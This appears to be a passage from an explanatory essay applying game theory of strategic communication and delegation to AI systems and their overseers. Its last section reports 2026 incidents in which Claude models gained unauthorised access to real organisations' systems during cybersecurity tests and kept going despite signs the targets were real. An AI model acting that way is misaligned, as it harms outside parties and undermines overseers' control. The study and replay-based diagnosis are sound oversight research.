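This evidence is encouraging but limited. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, so it corrected for any consistent exaggeration. Vagueness usually made the models' results worse. An AI that trains for a long time with an overseer who adjusts slowly would have more to gain from exaggerating. *Truthful AI Advisors* also cites simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned the game by reinforcement and tended to send less informative messages as the bias grew.

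### When a smaller bias makes reports worse

The factor of one third is specific to the uniform distribution, but losses are roughly proportional to a small bias under other distributions too. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) allows some states to be more likely than others and lets the bias vary with the state. If the bias shrinks by the same factor in every state, the intervals in the best equilibria shrink roughly by the square root of that factor, and both sides' losses shrink roughly in proportion to the bias.

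When the states are equally likely, Dilmé's result for the length $L$ of the interval around $\theta$ is approximately

$$\frac{d\,L(\theta)^2}{d\theta} = 8\,b(\theta).$$

The intervals get longer as $\theta$ rises where the AI wants more than the overseer, and shorter where it wants less. With a constant bias, $L^2 = 8b\theta$, and averaging $L^2/12$ over all states again gives $b/3$.

Surprisingly, this relationship allows an AI's ranges to be widest where its bias is smallest. Suppose an AI likes moderate schedules, so it wants slightly more testing than the overseer for programs that need under 60 hours and slightly less for those that need over 60. If its bias is proportional to the distance from 60, its ranges widen up to 60 hours and narrow above that.

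Suppose its developers halve the bias for programs above 60 hours and change nothing else. The ranges above 60 narrow more slowly, so the reports on large programs become vaguer. Integrating Dilmé's formula shows that the overseer's expected loss rises by 4 per cent, even though the AI agrees with her more closely. If the AI set the hours itself, the same change would lower her loss by 17 per cent.

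Dilmé gives the example of a central banker who tones down announcements to steady the economy. A new banker who is less biased about high states and equally biased about low ones may communicate worse, leaving everyone worse off. But reducing the bias always helps if it shrinks by the same proportion in every state or points the same way in every state.

### Letting the AI decide

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) concluded that a principal should let a better-informed agent decide, rather than ask for its advice, unless their conflict is large relative to her uncertainty. Dilmé's result extends this to a wide range of payoffs and distributions when the bias $b$ is small, because the loss from relying on advice is proportional to $b$, which exceeds the loss from delegating, proportional to $b^2$, once $b$ is small enough.

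The table gives the overseer's expected loss in the uniform case. In the last column, the AI may choose any action up to $1-b$, the best limit the overseer can set.

| Bias $b$ | Intervals | AI reports, overseer decides | AI decides | AI decides up to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.0003 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
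| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

Without advice, the overseer's loss is the variance of $\theta$, which is $1/12$. The AI's bias is "large relative to her uncertainty" when it exceeds the standard deviation of $\theta$, about 0.29. Below that, she should let the AI decide. Between 0.25 and 0.29, she still does better to delegate, even though the AI can't tell her anything credible. With the limit, delegation beats deciding alone until the bias reaches 0.5.

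Delegation achieves this only if the overseer gives up the power to correct the AI. When the AI schedules 41 hours, she can infer that the program needs 40, and she will want to change the number. If she can change it, the AI will expect her to and exaggerate, and its reports will become vague again. *Optimally Biased Expertise* likewise notes that in models of this kind, any misalignment gives the principal a reason to override the agent's recommendation.

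### Keeping a veto

Dessein found that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict is extreme. The testing example, with losses now measured in squared hours, shows how this can happen. Suppose the AI proposes a number of hours and the overseer can only accept it or fall back on the usual 50.

If the AI always proposed its ideal number, she would reject any proposal between 50 and 52 hours, because the program would then need between 49 and 51 hours and 50 would be closer than the proposal to what it needs. An AI whose ideal is between 51 and 52 hours would rather inflate its proposal to just over 52 than get 50. She then has reason to distrust proposals just above 52, so an AI whose ideal is just above 52 must inflate its proposal too.

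In the simplest equilibrium, a program that needs 49 to 51 hours gets 50. If it needs between 51 and 53, the AI proposes 54, which is just high enough for the overseer to accept. Every other program gets one hour more than it needs. The veto reduces the overseer's loss on the first group, but the overshoot in the second increases it by five times as much. Overall, the veto raises her expected loss by about 5 per cent.

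The veto does less damage in other equilibria, but it always leaves the overseer worse off as long as the AI still gets the schedule it wants for programs far from 50 hours. The schedules the veto affects still exceed what she wants by an hour on average, and the excess now varies around that average.

The result depends on the fallback and on what the AI can propose. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) cites a model by Marino in which a veto can beat delegation even when the bias is small, because the veto discourages the agent from proposing poor projects. It also cites work by Mylovanov showing that a principal who chooses the fallback carefully can use a veto to get the best possible outcome.

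### What the case for delegation assumes

The overseer can compare $b/3$ with $b^2$ only if she knows the AI's bias. If there is a one in twenty chance that the AI wants 30 extra hours instead of one, letting it decide raises her average loss from 1 squared hour to about 46. Its reports also become harder to interpret, so the larger loss doesn't settle whether she should let it decide or rely on its reports. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) note in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that either option can be better when the size or direction of the conflict depends on something only the agent knows.

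A bias may also vary with circumstances neither side has seen yet. In Jain and Roy's model, it depends on future demand, and the principal can publish a forecast before the expert reports. In their main example, an exact forecast lets the expert send five distinct messages when demand is weak, but nothing credible when it is strong. The best forecast is deliberately imprecise. It allows four messages after one announcement and two after the other, and lowers the principal's loss by about 6 per cent. She could still use the exact data for her own decision, since the expert's incentive to exaggerate depends only on what she publishes.

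Another assumption is that the losses are bounded. In the testing example, the worst the AI does is schedule one hour too many. Suppose an AI with control of the release could also cause a disaster with a loss of 1,000,000 on the same scale (squared hours), and that the overseer would never cause it herself. Keeping the decision adds 32 to her loss, so she should keep it if delegation brings a chance of disaster above about 1 in 31,000. For a nearly aligned AI, limiting what the AI can do would usually be better than keeping the decision. If it can set the testing hours but has no access to the release, she gets the small loss from delegation without the risk of disaster.

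The overseer may also have information of her own. Suppose she knows how much the customer relies on the program, which adds 0 to 20 hours to the testing it needs. If the AI decides, she loses 1 because of its bias and 33.3 because it lacks her information. If it reports and she decides, she loses 33.0. Her information doesn't change what the AI reports, because both want the same adjustment for the customer. Letting the AI decide is almost as good as keeping the decision here, but it would be clearly worse if her information mattered more.

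The overseer could instead tell the AI what she knows and let it decide. Because the AI adds an hour to everything, she has a reason to understate, so her reports are vague. But what she knows varies over a range of only 20 hours, and dividing that range into three intervals leaves a loss of 6.4. The AI's bias adds 1, for a total of 7.4, far less than the loss of 33 when the AI reports and she decides. When the two can talk, the side with less to report should report and the other should decide.

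The $b/3$ loss can disappear when the overseer chooses only between yes and no, as many overseers do. Garfagnini and colleagues study an agent who recommends accepting or rejecting a project. Suppose a program is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The overseer gains 1 from releasing a sound program and loses 1 from releasing a faulty one, so she would release it if it were more likely sound than not. The AI gets an extra 0.2 from releasing a sound program, so it recommends release whenever the program has a more than 45 per cent chance of being sound.

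The overseer does best to follow the recommendation, because most of the programs that the AI recommends are well above that mark. Under Garfagnini and colleagues' assumptions about the AI's evidence, her expected payoff is 0.248, whether she follows the advice or lets the AI decide, compared with 0.25 if she could see the evidence herself. For a small bias $b$, the loss is about $b^2/16$, so she loses no more by asking for advice than by delegating. They also show that if she has her own evidence about the project, she does strictly better by taking advice and keeping the decision than by delegating.

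People rely on advice more often than Dessein's result suggests they should. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran a laboratory experiment in which only the worker knew which of four situations had arisen. The manager and the worker preferred the same project in three of the situations and had opposed preferences in the fourth. Managers could either hear the worker's message and decide themselves, or delegate the decision and rule out some of the projects.

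The managers often made the decision themselves, and greater alignment didn't reliably make them delegate more. When they did delegate, they ruled out more projects as a conflict became more likely. Workers almost always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it when they didn't, so their messages were more informative than the simplest equilibria predict. The two sides usually agree completely in that setting, but an AI with a constant bias always has a small reason to exaggerate.

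### When both sides hold information and must coordinate

When two agents each know something the other needs, letting one of them decide doesn't prevent vague reports. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies two division managers and a headquarters that knows neither manager's local conditions. The managers could stand for an AI and a person, or for two AIs with a human overseer as headquarters.

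Manager 1 sees $\theta_1$ and manager 2 sees $\theta_2$, which are independent and uniform around zero. The profits of the two divisions are

$$\pi_1 = -(d_1-\theta_1)^2 - \delta(d_1-d_2)^2,\qquad \pi_2 = -(d_2-\theta_2)^2 - \delta(d_1-d_2)^2,$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two decisions and $\delta$ measures the need for coordination. Manager 1 maximises $\lambda\pi_1 + (1-\lambda)\pi_2$, and manager 2 does the reverse. The alignment parameter $\lambda$ runs from one half, where each manager cares equally about both divisions, to 1, where each cares only about his or her own. Headquarters maximises $\pi_1 + \pi_2$.

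At $\lambda = 1/2$ the managers are a team. Their total loss has the same form as in the delivery example, with $k = 2\delta$. They can report exactly what they see, and they reach the pooled optimum whether they or headquarters make the decisions. Alonso and colleagues remark that an organisation would always choose this value if it could.

Above one half, each manager exaggerates. If manager 1's conditions call for a high $d_1$, headquarters will compromise more than manager 1 would like, so the manager reports more extreme conditions. The managers exaggerate even more to each other, because their goals differ more from each other's than from headquarters'. Headquarters therefore always gets better reports than the managers give each other, but managers who decide for themselves can use everything they know about their own divisions.

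The table gives the total expected loss, calculated from the paper's formulas, when $\delta = 1/2$ and each division's conditions have a variance of 1.

| $\lambda$ | Each manager decides | Headquarters decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.51 | 0.670 | 0.671 |
| 0.55 | 0.681 | 0.687 |
| 0.70 | 0.726 | 0.727 |
| 0.90 | 0.790 | 0.759 |
| 1.00 | 0.822 | 0.769 |

Central control becomes better when $\lambda$ is a little above 0.71. Alonso and colleagues prove that separate decisions are strictly better for every positive $\delta$ if $\lambda$ is between $1/2$ and $17/28$. At $17/28$, managers give their own division about one and a half times as much weight as the other. Central control is better only if managers are more biased than that and the need for coordination is large.

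A great need for coordination does not necessarily favour headquarters when the managers are nearly aligned. As $\delta$ rises, headquarters pays less attention to each division's own conditions, so the managers exaggerate more in their reports to headquarters to make up for it. They exaggerate less to each other, because each becomes more willing to adjust to what the other says. As $\delta$ grows without limit, the two arrangements become equally good.

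Even when managers are nearly aligned, the misalignment loss under both arrangements grows roughly in proportion to the bias rather than to its square. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.51 to 0.55 makes the bias five times as large and the misalignment loss about five times as large in both columns. A single well-informed AI could avoid this by deciding alone, but here each decision depends partly on what someone else has seen, so someone always has to rely on a biased report.

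## Can a failure be traced to information or to goals?

When an AI gives its overseer a vague report because its goal differs from hers, she may make a bad decision for lack of information. An investigator could try to separate the effects of information and goals by changing one at a time and seeing how much of the loss goes away. This works in some cases, but in others it gives contradictory answers because the loss can't be divided between the two causes.

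### Four combinations

The goal can be shared or biased, and the information can be pooled or divided. For each of the four combinations, the table shows how much worse off the overseer is than with a shared goal and pooled information. The units differ between rows.

| Example | Neither cause | Divided information only | Biased goal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery: the AI prefers to arrive an hour later | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
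| Testing: the AI prefers an extra hour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| File Deletion Game: the AI gains 4 whenever code runs | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the delivery example (with $k = \sigma^2 = 1$), the losses from the two causes add. Pooling the information reduces the loss by 1/3 whatever the AI's goal is, and correcting the goal reduces it by 2/3 regardless of what the agents can see. This depends on the bias being constant. If the AI instead triples every delay, the causes interact, because showing the overseer the traffic data then hurts her.

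In the testing example, an AI with the overseer's goal would report the exact number of hours, so divided information alone does no harm. If the AI is biased but the overseer can see the number herself, she sets the hours and loses nothing. She loses 33 squared hours, or about $b/3$ on the scale from 0 to 1, only when the AI is biased and she can't see the number.

An investigator who corrected the AI's goal first would attribute the whole loss to goals, while one who first showed the overseer the data would attribute it all to information. The definition of misalignment loss used so far changes the goal and keeps the information structure the same, so it attributes the loss to goals, but this is only a convention. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value in game theory does, assigns 16.5 to each cause. That split is no more informative, since either repair alone would save 33.

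Halving the AI's bias lowers the loss from 33 to 16.6. If the overseer instead finds out for herself whether the program needs more or less than 50 hours, the loss falls to 16.3. For a small bias, the loss is roughly a third of the bias multiplied by the range of hours she is unsure about. Because the two are multiplied, the loss can't be divided into a part caused by the bias and a part caused by her uncertainty.

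The File Deletion Game has the opposite pattern. Suppose the AI gets a private benefit of 4 whenever the code runs, and both agents know the version and the code type. The AI still runs legacy code on version 2.0, because its gain of 4 outweighs the harm of 1, and the overseer gets 7/4 instead of 2. She also gets 7/4 if they share the goal but not the information, and if they share neither, so repairing only one of the two doesn't raise her payoff. Someone who tried each repair separately might conclude that neither information nor goals contributed to the loss. The same is true for any private benefit between 1 and 5.

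### Why watching the AI may not be enough

When the information is divided, an AI with a private benefit of 4 runs legacy code and asks about modern code, exactly as an unbiased AI does. An observer could watch both for years without finding a difference. The two AIs behave differently only in situations where different actions best serve their goals.

Bad behaviour can be just as hard to interpret, because mismatched conventions and different priors can both look like a different goal.

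A tester can learn more by changing what the agents see. Suppose the overseer can now see the code type as well as the version, and the AI knows this. With legacy code, an unbiased AI gets 1.5 on average by asking and 1 by running the code, so it should start asking. An AI with a private benefit of 4 gets 3.5 by asking and 5 by running the code, so it keeps running the code.

This test uses Garber and colleagues' result that always asking is among the best plans if the overseer knows everything the AI knows. An AI that still avoids asking may therefore have a different goal. But some plans without asking may be equally good, so the tester should choose cases where asking is strictly better.

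Changing the stakes can reveal smaller biases. An AI with a private benefit of 0.5 from running the code would pass the test above, because it would stop if it knew that running the code would do harm worth 1. If it knew the harm was only 0.1, it would run the code, while an unbiased AI would still stop. By gradually lowering the harm, a tester could estimate the size of the bias.

The same approach works outside this game.

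| What the tester changes | If the loss disappears | If the loss remains |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer sees the AI's observations directly | The failure depended on divided information, and perhaps also on a bias | Suspect the AI's goal, the convention or different priors |
| The AI sees the overseer's observations | The AI lacked something she knew | Suspect its goal, or its use of evidence |
| An agent known to share her goal replaces the AI and sees the same things | The AI's goal or ability mattered | Suspect the information or the convention |
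| Both agents receive the same code for their messages | They had been using different conventions | Suspect the information or the AI's goal |

The first row shows why one successful repair doesn't rule out other causes. In the testing example, showing the overseer the data removes the whole loss but leaves the bias in place, and the bias will do harm again the next time she has to rely on a report. The File Deletion Game shows that a tester should also try repairs together, because two that fail separately may succeed in combination.

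Both agents also need to know about the change and have time to adjust. If the AI doesn't know that the overseer can now see the code type, it has good reason to keep its old rule, even if it shares her goal.

Li and colleagues came close to a clean test of this kind. They made agents disclose all their facts in their first messages and changed nothing else.

### Three published ways to divide the problem

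In 2024 Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, studied several people who each leave every decision to an AI of their own. They call the people principals and score the AIs from 0 to 1 on four measures:

- *Individual alignment* is how similar an AI's preferences are to its principal's, once both payoffs are on a common scale.
- *Individual capability* is how well an AI responds to what the others do, on a scale from its worst possible response to its best.
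- *Collective alignment* is how similar the AIs' preferences are to each other.
- *Collective capability* is how far the AIs get from the worst equilibrium towards the highest total payoff.

Any one of these four can change while the other three stay the same. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that the principals' loss is at most the sum of terms for misaligned AIs, individual mistakes and poor cooperation, plus a remainder. This doesn't show that the actual loss is a sum of separate contributions from these causes.

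If a second AI takes the user's place in the File Deletion Game and everyone has the same payoff, both alignment scores are 1. If the pair follows the legacy convention, each AI responds perfectly to the other, so individual capability is also 1. Collective capability is only 0.2, because the pair's payoff of 3/4 is a fifth of the way from the worst equilibrium's payoff, 1/2, to the team optimum, 7/4.

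If the first AI follows the modern convention and the second follows the legacy one, their individual capabilities fall to 0.25 and 0. The framework therefore counts a mismatch between two sensible conventions as incompetence in both AIs. The information loss doesn't affect any score, because the benchmark is 7/4, the best that any pair of rules can achieve, rather than the pooled optimum of 2.

Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment was much easier to estimate from data than capability. To judge capability, an observer has to know what the agents could have achieved, which the agents may never show. But their data included the payoffs of both the principals and the AIs. Nobody can observe a real AI's payoff directly, and the File Deletion Game shows that its actions may reveal little about it.

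In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) sorts failures along three axes. The objectives axis is how well a system's formal objective captures what people want, the information axis is how well they can observe and check the system, and the principals axis is whose interests the system serves.

LaCroix's main example is predictive policing. A police force wants to reduce crime, but its system learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where officers have patrolled before. The system sends more officers to the same places, where they make more arrests. The objective is wrong, and the people most affected are the least able to correct it. LaCroix calls the axes orthogonal because progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others, but stresses that problems on one can make the others worse. The framework helps diagnose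 failures but doesn't quantify them. Unlike a model with a single overseer, its principals axis covers the harm an AI can do to other people even while serving its overseer perfectly.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) trace agency loss, the gap between the outcome a principal intended and the one she gets, to agents with different goals who can hide their actions or what they know. In their example, an employer can't see how hard a gold miner works. With a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the expected profit is \$1,000. A bonus of \$100 for finding gold makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the expected profit to about \$1,433. A miner who wanted what the employer wants would have worked hard without a bonus, so here too the hidden effort does harm only when the goals also differ.

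The two 2026 papers disagree about whether divided information is a problem in isolation. Rauba and colleagues say it is not, because agents with fully aligned incentives report truthfully. LaCroix says it can cause failures even when incentives are identical.

Rauba and colleagues are right about the testing example, where the AI can report the exact number of hours without penalty. But in the File Deletion Game, where the AI can only ask or not ask, the pair still falls 1/4 below the pooled optimum even when the AI is honest. Rauba and colleagues also point out that a supervising model can't take in everything its subordinates have seen, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. A truthful report must then leave something out, so LaCroix's claim is the safer general rule.

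The disagreement affects which remedy to choose. Rauba and colleagues recommend better incentives, monitoring and screening. A bonus would not help a File Deletion pair that already shares a goal, but one extra bit in the AI's message would remove all of the pair's information loss.

### A false briefing and real harm

A case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a failure came from information or from goals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

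Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had kept calling the internet a simulation, so they seemed merely misinformed. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems as well as a security failure. In September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation because it had rested only on the models' statements about their beliefs.

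The September assessment judged the behaviour misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Much of the support for this judgement comes from tests that replayed part of an incident with one thing changed.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It therefore mostly failed to interpret the evidence correctly during the incident, although it was able to.

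The researchers then replayed the moment before the model committed to a harmful plan and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead about 45 per cent of the time, the same as before. If the only problem had been a false belief that the internet wasn't real, weakening that belief should have changed what the model did.

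Telling the model bluntly that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, although in 22 per cent of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The researchers also gave the unedited record to other models. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined to take the next step every time, while Mythos 5 usually took it. The models had the same evidence, so the difference must lie in the models themselves, though it could be in their judgement as well as their goals.

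Even the model's stated belief didn't justify what it did. At one point it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 per cent when asked why it was continuing. At 5 per cent, an AI that shared its overseers' goal would go ahead only if the possible harm was less than 19 times the value of completing the exercise. The value of a practice exercise seems unlikely to be even a nineteenth of the harm of breaking into a stranger's system.

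Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to its behaviour, which depended on what it believed about permission. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the target from about 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition cut it to zero.

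This case looks more like misinformation, but Anthropic still called the behaviour reckless. The model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays. When researchers asked who had given it permission, it admitted every time that it had none. An AI that shares its overseer's goal will check a doubtful assumption if checking is easy and a mistake could do serious harm. Failing to check can therefore be evidence about an AI's goal, even if the AI sincerely holds the false belief.

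Some results fit neither cause well. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were part of the exercise made it stop at once 90 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. The model still had the information, and nothing suggests that its goal had changed. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues partly because it was already doing so. In another incident, an internal research model had lost access to its assigned target. When new instructions let it abandon an impossible task without penalty, it gave up within four turns in every replay.

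Different priors may also have contributed. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume that they are in one whenever they are unsure. That could explain why Mythos 5 kept saying it was in a simulation, but not why its actions stayed the same when its statements changed.

The tests have limits. Most replays began partway through an incident, so a model may have continued harmful behaviour that was already in the record. AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic also built a similar exercise inside an actual simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and each time it treated the systems or the people as fake. It was right, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do to systems it believed were real. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for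 a model to hold a belief. The company has agreed to give METR, which evaluates AI models, access for an independent investigation.

Information still matters even if the models were judged to be misaligned. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models would also have prevented most of the harm by stopping at the first strong sign that a system was real. As in the testing example, either fix could have been enough, so assigning a percentage to each cause isn't meaningful.

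A separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute offers a rough comparison, because the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model still took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. This kind of failure therefore does not require an accidental connection. But the task was different, and a model that knows it is on the real internet may still mistake the people it meets there for part of the exercise.
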